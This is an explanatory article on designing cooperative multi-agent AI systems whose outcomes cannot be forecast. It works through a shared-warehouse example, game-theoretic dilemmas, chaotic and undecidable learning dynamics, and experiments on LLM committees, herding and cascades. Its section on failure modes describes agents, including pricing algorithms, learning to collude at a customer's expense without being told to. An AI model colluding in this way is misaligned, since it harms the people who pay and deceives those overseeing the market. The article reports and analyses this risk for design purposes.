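# Designing cooperative multi-agent AI systems for outcomes that cannot be forecast

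## What these systems are and what it means that their outcomes cannot be forecast

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by observing its surroundings, acting on them, and observing the results. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another in a shared environment. Recent agents usually run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to write, plan and produce code. The model itself only turns input into output. The rest of the agent is ordinary code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. This code composes the prompts, calls tools such as a database or a browser, keeps track of the task, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person stepping in.

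The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses independent work on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. The paper also notes that people use the word both for a system that merely calls a tool and for one that changes its behaviour over time. In a group, the second kind causes more trouble for the designer, because the other agents and people it must deal with cannot count on it to behave next month as it does today.

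### A warehouse network

In a hypothetical example, twelve agents run the daily business of three warehouses that several firms share. Five purchasing agents order stock for three retailers. Four scheduling agents book loading bays and lorries; one works for the company that operates the warehouses and the others for three suppliers who deliver there. Three repair agents arrange technicians and spare parts for the conveyors and cold rooms. Two of these belong to one maintenance firm and the third to its competitor. All twelve can send messages and read a common calendar, but no firm sees the instructions another firm has given its agents, and any firm can change its agents whenever it likes.

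The example is invented but plausible. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts and process purchase orders for large corporations, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't*, from the trade publication PYMNTS. *Helicase* (2026), a paper on mapping supply chains with LLM agents, dates research on the idea to the early 2000s. It gives four reasons why industry made little use of it: the agents' logic was expensive to write and debug, the systems did not scale beyond toy problems, coordination between agents was fragile, and agents with fixed rules could not handle situations the rules did not cover. *Helicase* credits LLMs with addressing all four. That is easy to accept for the cost of writing agents and for their general knowledge, but harder for coordination.

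Ownership also matters. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name automated warehouses as a setting controlled tightly enough to avoid the most severe multi-agent risks. That is true of a warehouse with one owner and one software supplier, but the network above includes nine firms, and nobody controls all twelve agents.

### Common interests and mixed motives

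The two repair agents of the same maintenance firm are in a common-interest setting because they rank all outcomes identically. Hammond and colleagues use the term strictly, so it excludes two agents that each try to get the last free technician for their own employer. Those agents' goals are similar but not the same, since only one of them can succeed.

Most dealings in the network are mixed-motive, meaning the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Every firm loses if the loading yard jams, but each would like its own lorries unloaded first. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two arrested accomplices who must separately decide whether to betray each other. In the warehouse, two suppliers' scheduling agents, A and B, must each decide whether to book only the bay slots they need for a busy morning or twice as many as insurance against delays.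 The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first.

| | B books what it needs | B books double |
|---|---|---|
| **A books what it needs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A books double** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B books only what it needs, A gets 5 by booking double and 3 by booking only what it needs. If B books double, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 otherwise. A therefore does better by booking double whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. The dilemma arises whenever exploiting a cooperative partner yields more than mutual cooperation, which yields more than mutual defection, which yields more than being exploited (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0).

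An equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the table, the only equilibrium is for both parties to double book. Many situations have several equilibria, and an observer cannot tell from a list of them which one the parties will reach.

Hammond and colleagues note that in a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff even if the opponent departs from equilibrium. A developer can therefore perfect an agent without knowing which opponents it will face. Common-interest and mixed-motive settings offer no such guarantee in general, so how well an agent does in them depends on who the other agents are.

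The commons problem extends the dilemma to many parties and a shared resource. Suppose any firm may put pallets in the cold room at no charge. Each extra pallet benefits the firm that stores it, while the crowding harms everyone, so no firm gains by holding back alone and the room fills until it is of little use to anybody. Both this and the Prisoner's Dilemma are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all lose if nobody cooperates. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built a test in which groups of LLM agents managed a fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figure is out of date. The mechanism that Hammond and colleagues describe depends less on a model's ability. Once one agent takes too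 much, the others often take more in response, which speeds up the depletion.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how closely their goals agree.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal. The maintenance firm's two repair agents each find a conveyor that is due for service, and each stops its conveyor at ten o'clock, assuming the other line will carry the load. Either plan would have worked alone, but together they halt the warehouse. Hammond and colleagues produced the same effect with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early LLM. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with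 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The failures came mainly from teaching the copies different conventions, each sound in itself, rather than from the limited ability of a model that is now long obsolete.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. The term is broader here than in ordinary speech, covering every outcome of a mixed-motive setting that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. The two suppliers' agents that both book double are in conflict in this sense, even though they exchange no angry messages. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

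Collusion is unwanted cooperation, usually in secret and at somebody else's expense. If the repair agents of the two competing maintenance firms bid for the same jobs, they could learn from experience that both earn more when neither undercuts the other. The warehouse operator would then pay more, even though nobody had told the agents to collude. In a real case, German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. A 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The evidence is indirect because it rests on prices and not on any record of an agreement, but competition should have pushed margins down.

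The distinction matters because the remedies differ and sometimes work against each other. Letting agents exchange messages freely would have saved the two conveyors, but it would also make it easier for the rival repair agents to keep their prices high. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, whereas greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. Making each agent more faithful to its own firm doesn't help much either, as long as the firms' interests diverge.

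### What a designer may be unable to know

An outcome forecast is a prediction of what a group of interacting agents will bring about. It can give a single outcome or the probabilities of several. People who call an outcome unforecastable may mean that they cannot predict which outcome will occur, cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, or cannot even list them.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which only the outcome of a single run could not be forecast. It used the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Shipments take about two weeks, only the retailer sees customer demand, and all four share the goal of the lowest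 total cost. In the best configuration, LLM agents in the four roles cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. Yet total costs varied widely across 30 runs of the same 25-week game, with the same demand, prompts and structure.

| Model behind all four agents | Mean total cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
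| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

Demand was identical in every run, so the spread came from the agents' own decisions. In the runs with Qwen-3 4B, where Long and colleagues traced the orders week by week, orders varied little from run to run at the retailer but a great deal at the factory, because each agent's small variations became the next agent's input. The differences also grew over the weeks. They persisted even when every order was decided by a majority vote among 10 or 100 draws, so Long and colleagues attribute them to the agents' ordering policy rather than to random noise in the model's output. These are small models, and stronger ones may well be steadier. Still, coordination was fragile even in a group with a common goal and no outsiders, which is about the easiest case there is.

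Nobody could have predicted the cost of the thirty-first run, but the first thirty give a rough distribution, and a firm can set money aside for a bad result as an insurer does. The firm loses those probabilities when conditions change, because the frequencies describe four particular agents with particular prompts. In the warehouse network, a competitor may switch to another model or rewrite its agent's instructions without telling anyone, and then two hundred mornings without trouble are weak evidence about the next one. The operator can still list what might happen (late lorries, higher prices, a shortage of bay slots) but has no sound basis for the odds. The joint behaviour of some learning agents has even been proved unpredictable in principle.

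Being unable to list the possible outcomes is worse than being unable to assign them probabilities, and ordinary decision theory offers little help with it. Helgeson (2018) explains why in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. The theory starts from a table with a row for every available act, a column for every way the relevant circumstances could turn out, and a consequence in each cell. The orthodox rule weights the consequences by probability and picks the act with the best average. Other rules do without probabilities, for instance by picking the act whose worst consequence is least bad. All of them presuppose that someone has already filled in the table, but interacting agents can produce outcomes that nobody included in it. Hammond and colleagues recount how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon that each reset its price in response to the other raised the price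 of a biology textbook to $24 million, an outcome that neither seller is likely to have listed as possible.

The harder cases involve deep uncertainty, a term that RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. A designer who knows all of these but not which outcome will occur faces ordinary risk. Definitions of deep uncertainty vary. *Managing deep uncertainty* assumes that people can list the plausible futures but cannot rank them, while Helgeson also counts incomplete knowledge of where an action may lead. The wider definition fits agents better, given cases like the textbook. Disagreement about value, which RAND includes, can also arise in the warehouses, where a retailer may accept a congested yard as long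 as its own shelves are full, but the operator will not.

### Robustness, adaptability and resilience

Suppose one supplier replaces its scheduling agent overnight. The old agent kept every order on its list until the lorry left. The new one drops any order the buyer has not confirmed by six in the morning, and nobody has told the retailers.

Robustness is acceptable performance across many conditions without any change to the system. The network is robust to the replacement if, say, each warehouse holds three days of spare stock, so that the missing pallets do no harm and the other eleven agents carry on exactly as before. Adaptability is the capacity of the agents or their operators to change their behaviour when conditions change. Here the purchasing agents would notice that unconfirmed orders disappear and would start to confirm them, or would buy elsewhere. Resilience is the capacity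 to withstand a disruption, recover from it and be better prepared for the next. If the shelves do run empty on Tuesday, it shows in how far service falls, how soon it returns, and whether a similar replacement a month later does less damage, perhaps because the operator now requires a day's trial of every new agent. (Researchers have proposed a measure of this for cooperating groups.)

The distinction between robustness and adaptability used here follows *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (Wang, Zhang and Li, 2026), which is about radio networks but defines both terms for systems in general. It treats both as parts of resilience, along with the ability to recover from degraded or interrupted service. Usage is not settled, and the survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats robustness as part of adaptability, so a design called "adaptable" may only be able to tolerate the loss of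 an agent.

These terms are worth distinguishing because a system can have one of the properties without the others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined agents that learn to work together by trial and error. It describes some systems that recovered well from a bad starting position but failed under constant noise, and others that coped with noise but could not recover from an unusual position, often because they had rarely encountered one in training. The costs also differ. Spare stock costs money every day, even when nothing goes wrong. Adaptation is cheaper unless all five purchasing agents respond to the same missed delivery by ordering from the same second supplier and exhaust its stock too.

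The design question is how to build such a group so that its agents keep cooperating through events whose probabilities nobody could estimate, including some that nobody had thought of. The same question applies when judging a group that someone else has built. The designer first finds out which outcomes can be forecast, because guarding against everything would be wasteful. For the rest, the designer needs a standard of success that does not depend on unreliable probabilities. The next steps are to design the agents, organize the group, set rules that bind agents with different goals, and prepare for surprises. The last steps are to test the system with unfamiliar partners and situations and decide whether the results justify using it.

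## Why learning agents can be unpredictable in principle

A learning agent adjusts its behaviour to its experience, which in a group consists largely of what the other agents did. Suppose one scheduling agent in the warehouse network finds that the early bay slots are empty on Mondays and moves its lorries there. The other three find the early slots crowded and the later ones free, and adjust in turn, so what the first agent learned soon stops being true. A forecaster who relies on last month's records can go wrong for the same reason, even if no firm has replaced or rewritten its agent.

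Learning agents can be hard to forecast because they may not settle into an equilibrium, even when the game is simple and every player learns by a respectable method. Sometimes they do adjust less and less until none of them has a reason to move, and a forecaster then only has to find that resting point. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes the common defence of equilibrium predictions as the claim that "the players will eventually get there."

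### Two routes to work

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large number of drivers who travel every day between the same two places by either of two routes. The delay on each route grows in proportion to its traffic. If each extra driver adds 0.3 units of delay on route one and 0.7 on route two, the delays are equal when 70% of the traffic takes route one, and no driver gains by switching. This equilibrium share, b, is the only one, and it also gives the lowest total travel time.

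Every day the drivers look at the previous day's delays and shift towards the faster route. They do so by the multiplicative weights update, a standard learning algorithm that multiplies the weight of each option by a factor that falls as the option's cost rises, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If a share x takes route one today, tomorrow's share is

x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))).

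Here a, the strength of the reaction, is the amount of traffic multiplied by a term that grows with the drivers' learning rate. It rises when drivers respond more sharply to a given delay and when there are more drivers.

The update multiplies the odds of route one, x/(1 − x), by exp(−a(x − b)). When route one has too much traffic, this factor is below one and drivers leave. When it has too little, the factor is above one and they come back. At x = b the factor is one and nothing changes.

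Whether the traffic returns to b after a small disturbance depends on the size of the correction. Let the share be b + d, with d small. The logarithm of the odds is then about d/(b(1 − b)) above its equilibrium value, and the update subtracts ad from it. Converting back to shares gives the next day's gap:

d' = (1 − a·b(1 − b)) · d.

The gap shrinks only if the factor in front of d lies between −1 and 1. For positive a, this means a·b(1 − b) must be less than 2. With b = 0.7, b(1 − b) is 0.21, so stability fails above a = 2/0.21, or about 9.5. Chotibut and colleagues give the same threshold. This calculation covers only small disturbances, but *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) states the stronger result that below the threshold the traffic reaches equilibrium from any start at which both routes carry some traffic.

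At a = 8 the factor is −0.68, so the drivers overshoot, but by less each day. From a start of 60%, the share on route one goes to 77%, 66%, 73%, 68% and 71%, approaching 70%. At a = 12 the factor is −1.52, so near the equilibrium each overshoot is larger than the last. The swings cannot grow indefinitely because the share must stay between 0% and 100%, and they settle into a two-day cycle. The table shows the formula's long-run results from the same 60% start.

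| Strength of reaction a | Long-run share on route one | Average share | Average travel time (best possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 12 | 46%, 94%, repeating | 70% | 1.27 |
| 13.5 | 37%, 98%, 53%, 92%, repeating | 70% | 1.31 |
| 20 | 13%, almost 100%, 97%, repeating | 70% | 1.78 |

For values of a between those in the last two rows, the traffic can become much harder to predict. At a = 16, a run that starts from 60.0% and another that starts from 60.1% stay within one percentage point of each other for five days. On the twelfth day, the first has 62% of the traffic on route one and the second has 47%. Miscounting one car in a thousand on the first day can therefore make a forecast for the second week unreliable.

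Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every b other than 50%, the system shows what is called Li–Yorke chaos once a is large enough. They show that it must then have a three-day cycle, like the one at a = 20. By a theorem that Li and Yorke published in 1975, a system of this kind with a cycle of length three has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. The system at a = 20 is chaotic in this sense, but a start of 60% still leads to a cycle that is easy to forecast.

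The exception is an even split between the routes (b = 50%), where traffic at worst alternates between two values, which it does when a is above 8. In heavy traffic, however, almost everyone takes the same road on the same day, and average travel time approaches twice the best possible.

The instability arises because all the drivers correct the same error at once. Slower learning helps, but for any fixed learning rate, however small, enough traffic makes the equilibrium unstable. Shrinking the learning rate over time does not solve the problem either. Chotibut and colleagues show that the chaotic period before things improve can be arbitrarily long, and that it never ends if traffic keeps growing slowly. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023), Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues let drivers take larger steps when the two routes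 had performed about equally and smaller ones when one had been clearly better, and still proved that chaos occurs. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) finds a similar threshold for a different kind of learning rule. The effect does not require many drivers, since *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) derives the same kind of formula for two players who start with identical probabilities.

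### Games drawn at random

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, investigated how common unpredictable learning is by generating games at random. Each game had two players with 50 possible moves each, and the payoffs stayed fixed while the players learned. Both players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists have found to match people's behaviour in experiments reasonably well. Each player keeps a score for every move, adds to it what the move would have earned against the opponent's current strategy, and plays high-scoring moves more often.

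The result depended mainly on how quickly old payoffs faded from the scores and on how opposed the two players' payoffs were. Play converged when memories were short and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss, but it usually became cyclic or chaotic when memories were long and the payoffs were unrelated. In the most irregular runs, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long stretch and then suddenly become one of the most likely. Some runs fluctuated for a long time before settling at a fixed point, which makes it hard to judge a system from a short trial.

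Chaotic motion can sometimes be predicted over the short term. If it has only a few dimensions, an observer can find a similar moment in past records and see what came next. Galla and Farmer often found so many dimensions that no reasonable amount of data would contain a close match. They conjecture, but do not prove, that some games cannot be learned by any method that relies on past play.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the work beyond two players. The broad pattern is as follows, with some overlap near the boundaries.

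| Players' payoffs | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | One resting point | Chaos |
| Roughly unrelated | One resting point | Cycles common near the boundary, otherwise chaos or several resting points |
| Aligned | One resting point | Several resting points |

As the number of players grows, the range of parameters that gives a single resting point shrinks, and calculations by Sanders and colleagues suggest that it vanishes as the number goes to infinity. With two players whose interests are exactly opposed, chaos appears only as memory becomes perfect, but with three or more players it appears over a range of long memories. The evidence for large groups is mostly analytical, because a game with ten players and ten moves each has a hundred billion payoffs, too many to simulate easily.

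The bottom row of the table matters most for cooperative systems. In these models, agents whose interests largely agree seem to avoid chaos, but if they have long memories, they may settle on any of several outcomes, depending on where they started. The ambulance example had the same structure, since either driving convention works if everybody follows it. A designer may therefore be able to predict that the agents will settle, but not which outcome they will settle on.

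Adding players does not always make learning more chaotic. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) studies a large population in which each player has two moves and plays a separate small game against every other player. When there is no built-in preference for either move, learning is stable if the rate of memory loss, divided by how strongly players favour high-scoring moves, exceeds (1 + Γ)/2 in the model's units. Γ is the correlation between the players' payoffs, from −1 for opposed to 1 for aligned. The threshold stays finite however many players there are.

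But in the stable region of this unbiased game, the players forget so quickly that each ends up choosing between the two moves as if by coin toss, so convergence doesn't show that they have learned anything useful. Chan and Galla also found that giving players built-in preferences enlarges the stable region and lets them settle on the moves they favour. That is some reason to give each scheduling agent its own default hour, although a loading yard is much more complicated than this model.

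### A game that imitates a computer

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that for some games, no procedure can correctly determine in every case, after a finite amount of work, whether learners that start from a given state will ever enter a given set of states. This means that reachability is undecidable in these games. Reachability questions include whether the four scheduling agents will ever all book the same hour and whether a group of learners will ever get close to an equilibrium.

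The proof starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. No general procedure can determine, for every such machine and every input, whether the machine eventually halts. Cardona and colleagues had already constructed a set of smooth equations whose solution simulates a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. Andrade and colleagues turn these equations into a two-player game, choosing payoffs so that the players' learning follows the equations exactly. The players learn by the replicator dynamic, which is the drivers' update with infinitely small steps.

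The starting strategies encode the program and its input, and a certain region of strategies represents the program halting with a particular output. Play enters that region if and only if the program halts with that output. A procedure that could always determine whether play in such games reaches a given region would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Chaos makes forecasts unreliable when the starting point is measured slightly wrong. Undecidability limits even a forecaster who knows the starting point, the payoffs and the learning rule exactly and has unlimited computing time. The forecaster can run the game forward to see whether play enters a given region, but until it does, there is in general no way to know whether it ever will.

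Milionis and colleagues prove that no learning rule can guarantee convergence to an equilibrium in every game if the rule is deterministic and depends only on the players' current strategies. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, every such rule has starting points from which play does not converge to an equilibrium. In a family of similar games, these rules fail to converge even to approximate equilibria. The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness or the history of play, and some random rules do reach approximate equilibria in every game. LLM agents typically use both randomness and history, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

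### How much of this applies to a real system

The undecidability result concerns specially constructed games and need not hold for any specific game. Andrade and colleagues guarantee only that a game with at most about 10¹⁷ moves is enough, although they expect the true number to be much smaller. Similarly, programmers can prove that a particular program halts even though the halting problem is undecidable in general. The theorem also assumes continuous time, whereas software learns in separate steps. For that kind of learning, Andrade and colleagues show only that a game can imitate a computer for a number of steps fixed in advance, and they leave open whether it can do so without that limit. Questions about a fixed number of rounds are also decidable if the agents are deterministic and their rules are known. For example, simulating the next thousand rounds would show whether four such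 agents will all book the same hour within that time.

Galla and Farmer argue that a game's position in their diagram gives a good estimate of how it will behave, because any given game could have come out of their random draw. That argument is weak for a designed system, since a designer chooses payoffs to give them structure. A charge for unused bay slots, for example, changes what every scheduling agent gains by double booking. But structure does not guarantee that learning will converge. The two-route game is a congestion game, in which a single quantity falls whenever any driver moves to a faster route. Many learning processes converge in such games, and the drivers fail to converge only because they take steps that are too large.

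Even when the path is chaotic, its averages may be predictable. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average share on route one converges exactly to b for every value of a, as the table above illustrates. Bielawski and colleagues also describe how often the traffic visits each range of shares in the long run, which lets them calculate average costs. They report that when b is a fraction such as 7/10 and a is very large, almost every starting point leads to a repeating cycle, which lasts ten days when b is 7/10. A forecaster who waits for the cycle to appear can predict each day's traffic.

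How useful averages are depends on what causes the harm. Average travel time exceeds the optimum by a fraction equal to the variance of the share divided by b(1 − b), so it can be 27% too high even when the average share is perfect. A cold room that holds the right amount on average still fails if it overflows every other day. Averages can also depend on where the system starts. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, Bielawski and colleagues find both a four-day and a six-day cycle, each of which attracts some starting points. They leave the extension to games with more strategies as an open problem.

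All of these models represent each agent as a short formula, and in most of them all agents update at the same time. LLM agents adapt through stored notes, changed prompts and retraining, so finding out how unstable groups of them are requires measurement.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

Publishing a forecast adds another difficulty, called reflexivity, because people and agents respond to the forecast and their response changes the outcome. Suppose 60 lorries would arrive at nine o'clock if the warehouse operator published nothing, and firms move one lorry to another time for every two in the published forecast. If the operator forecasts 60, firms move 30 and only 30 arrive, so the forecast is wrong because firms believed it. If the operator forecasts 40, firms move 20 and 40 arrive, as forecast.

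The operator can publish the previous day's count as the forecast and so find the right number without knowing how firms respond. The forecasts then run 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and approach 40. This works because firms respond only mildly to the forecast. If each forecast lorry deterred one and a half others, the correct forecast would be 24, but this method would never reach it from a first forecast of 30. The counts would be 15, 37.5 and 3.75, each further from 24 than the last.

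Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, analyse a richer version in which several forecasters predict the same outcome and each influences it, as when hedge funds predict a price and move it by trading on their predictions. They prove that one stable set of forecasts exists and has the smallest total error. The forecasters reach it if they revise their models slowly enough relative to their influence. At any fixed speed of revision, however, the system can become chaotic once their combined influence is large enough, and the arrival of new forecasters can be enough to cause this. In the warehouse network, a traffic forecast that works well while one firm uses it may fail once all nine do.

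Keeping the forecast private stops the scheduling agents from responding to it directly. But if the operator opens another bay because of the forecast, the agents will detect the extra space and fill it, so the forecast still affects the outcome it predicted.

### What a designer may infer

These results show that a designer cannot assume convergence just because each agent learns sensibly and a good equilibrium exists, since the two-route drivers satisfy both conditions and can still fail to converge. They do not show that any particular group of agents is unpredictable. A designer who relies on convergence has to demonstrate it for the actual agents and payoffs, with the number of agents and the speed of adaptation that the system will have. The outcome also has to be worth reaching, unlike the coin tosses in Chan and Galla's model. Even then, the demonstration may stop being valid if the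 system changes. The stability of the two-route system depends on a, so it may be lost when more drivers arrive or when the same drivers start to react faster. By analogy, a fifth supplier in the warehouse network, or an update that makes one firm's agent quicker, would be a reason to check again.

Designers can sometimes prove something useful about a system without predicting its path. Chotibut and colleagues show that once a exceeds 1/(b(1 − b)), the share of drivers on route one eventually enters a fixed interval and stays there, even if it never settles. With b = 0.7 and a = 16, that interval runs from about 25% to just under 100%. Nobody can predict far in advance how many drivers will take route two on a given morning, but after the initial period it will never be much more than three-quarters of them, so an engineer can build the road to carry that many.

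## Finding out which outcomes can be forecast

In most groups of agents, some outcomes can be forecast and others can't. In the warehouse network, the operator might forecast the number of lorries unloaded by noon to within two or three, but have no idea which supplier will get the eight o'clock bay. Predictability depends on the quantity, the period and what the forecaster knows, and a designer can measure it. Several research groups have run experiments on groups of LLM agents, and their findings seem at first to contradict one another.

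### Small changes in committees

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) gave committees of five LLM agents 12 policy questions, each with three options, on subjects such as health, immigration and climate. Each committee discussed its question for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent read up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote one of its own, and divided a total weight of 1 among the three options to show how strongly it favoured each.

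To remove random variation, the researchers ran the model (Qwen2.5-7B, a small one by current standards) with settings that gave identical results on exact reruns. They then varied only how each question was presented, using 20 versions: the original, ten rephrasings, and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

The discussions drifted apart anyway, and they often ended in different decisions. The measure of drift takes the average of the five agents' weights in each round and compares it between every pair of versions:

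D(t) = 2/(R(R − 1)) · Σ |pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)|, summed over all pairs i < j.

Here pᵢ(t) is the committee's average in version i after t rounds, and R is the number of versions, so 20 versions give 190 pairs. D grew over the rounds in nearly all the scenarios. For the decisions themselves, Shimao and colleagues use fragility, which is one minus the share of versions that led to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.60 means that 8 of the 20 versions led to the most common decision. With three options and 20 versions, fragility cannot exceed 0.65, so 0.60 is close to the worst possible result. Fragility was often lower when the same agents each judged once without discussion. The rewording already affected individual agents to some extent, and discussion tended to increase the effect.

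Commercial models add variation of their own. The researchers also ran committees on GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, which should make a model pick its most likely next word every time, but repeated runs of identical prompts still diverged. On one health question, the fitted growth rate implies that D doubled about every 31 rounds when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. It doubled every 13 rounds with roles alone, every 7 with five different models and no roles, and every 13 with both, so more variety does not always mean more instability.

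A later study, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), looked for the points where runs of the same discussion start to differ. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and under greedy decoding it always takes the token with the highest score. When the second-highest token scores almost as high, a slight change inside the model can swap the two, and every later agent then reads a different text. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai replayed a five-agent, 20-round discussion exactly, disturbed the model's internal numbers once at a chosen token, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. It changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at tokens with a narrow lead and in none of 2,560 trials at tokens with a wide one.

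They then let 15 of the changed discussions run to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, and the final decision in three. A discussion can therefore take a different course and still reach the same decision. These counts don't measure how often real committees split, because the researchers selected the cases and some of the disturbances were far larger than any rounding error in a computer.

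### Runaway popularity

In the Music Lab experiment (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), people downloaded unfamiliar songs from parallel online markets. Songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict in the markets where people could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with agents built on 13 different models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

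The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they knew only by title and lyrics. One after another, each agent picked four titles, read those lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. Each model had 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices. In eight worlds, 720 agents each saw the running count of recommendations beside titles in random order, and in the other eight, the most recommended titles also appeared at the top.

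In the world without counts, random halves of the agents gave every song nearly the same share of recommendations. With counts, worlds with the same model and songs produced different hits. Unpredictability here is the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all songs and all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. On average, models that reason step by step before answering scored modestly above the human benchmark, and the other models scored more than twice the benchmark. For all 13 models, when the counts also set the order of the list, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its share in the world without counts did.

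People's choices also recovered from bad starts. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than the first half did. Among the LLM populations, the match improved in some and worsened in others, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero.

The comparison with people is only approximate, because people listened to recordings while the agents read lyrics. More capable models also herded less. With sorted lists, three of the reasoning models, including GPT-5, were slightly more predictable than people. Today's best models are stronger than any of the 13, so the effect may well be smaller now. However, Hashemi and colleagues found that a model's lower susceptibility did not ensure that its populations corrected themselves.

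### Forecasts that worked

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) also studied how a choice spreads, and they predicted the result well. They placed 1,000 agents on a network and had a few of them share a political post at the start. Each time another of an agent's contacts shared the post, the researchers prompted the agent that m of its k contacts now supported it and asked whether to share it too. All agents ran on one small model, Mistral 7B, and had no memory of earlier decisions.

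The forecast came from questioning a single agent. For nearly every number of contacts up to 155, and every possible number of sharers among them, the researchers put the same question 200 times and recorded the fraction of yes answers, f(m, k). This took about two million queries for each post. An agent gets a new chance to say yes with every additional sharer, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

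F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) · (1 − f(2, k)) · … · (1 − f(m, k)).

Suppose an agent with three contacts decides to share a post with probability 0.1 after one of them shares it, 0.2 after two and 0.5 after three. If all three share it, the chance that the agent does too is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. An existing theory of cascades predicts the post's final reach from these probabilities and the number of contacts each agent has. The forecasts closely matched full simulations with LLM agents for four posts and three kinds of network. They also predicted what fraction of agents must share a post at the start for it to suddenly reach most of the network, though one post, and to a lesser extent another, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

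This agreement is unsurprising, since f describes such a simple agent completely. But a forecast that uses only the fraction of contacts who shared can fail, because the number of contacts also matters. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, whereas one that saw 20 of 100 share did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On networks with a few very well connected agents, a forecast averaged over numbers of contacts predicted that posts would spread widely from almost no initial sharers, when they needed between 6% and 15% of the agents. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, the averaged forecast failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the agents. No correction calculated from the network alone can fix these errors, which grow near the tipping point, where a forecast would be most useful.

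Larger groups can be easier to forecast than small ones. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the naming game. Agents meet in random pairs, each chooses one of two words, and both gain points if their words match. An agent remembers its last five encounters, which allows 1,365 possible memories. For each of four models, the researchers extracted the probability of choosing either word given each possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

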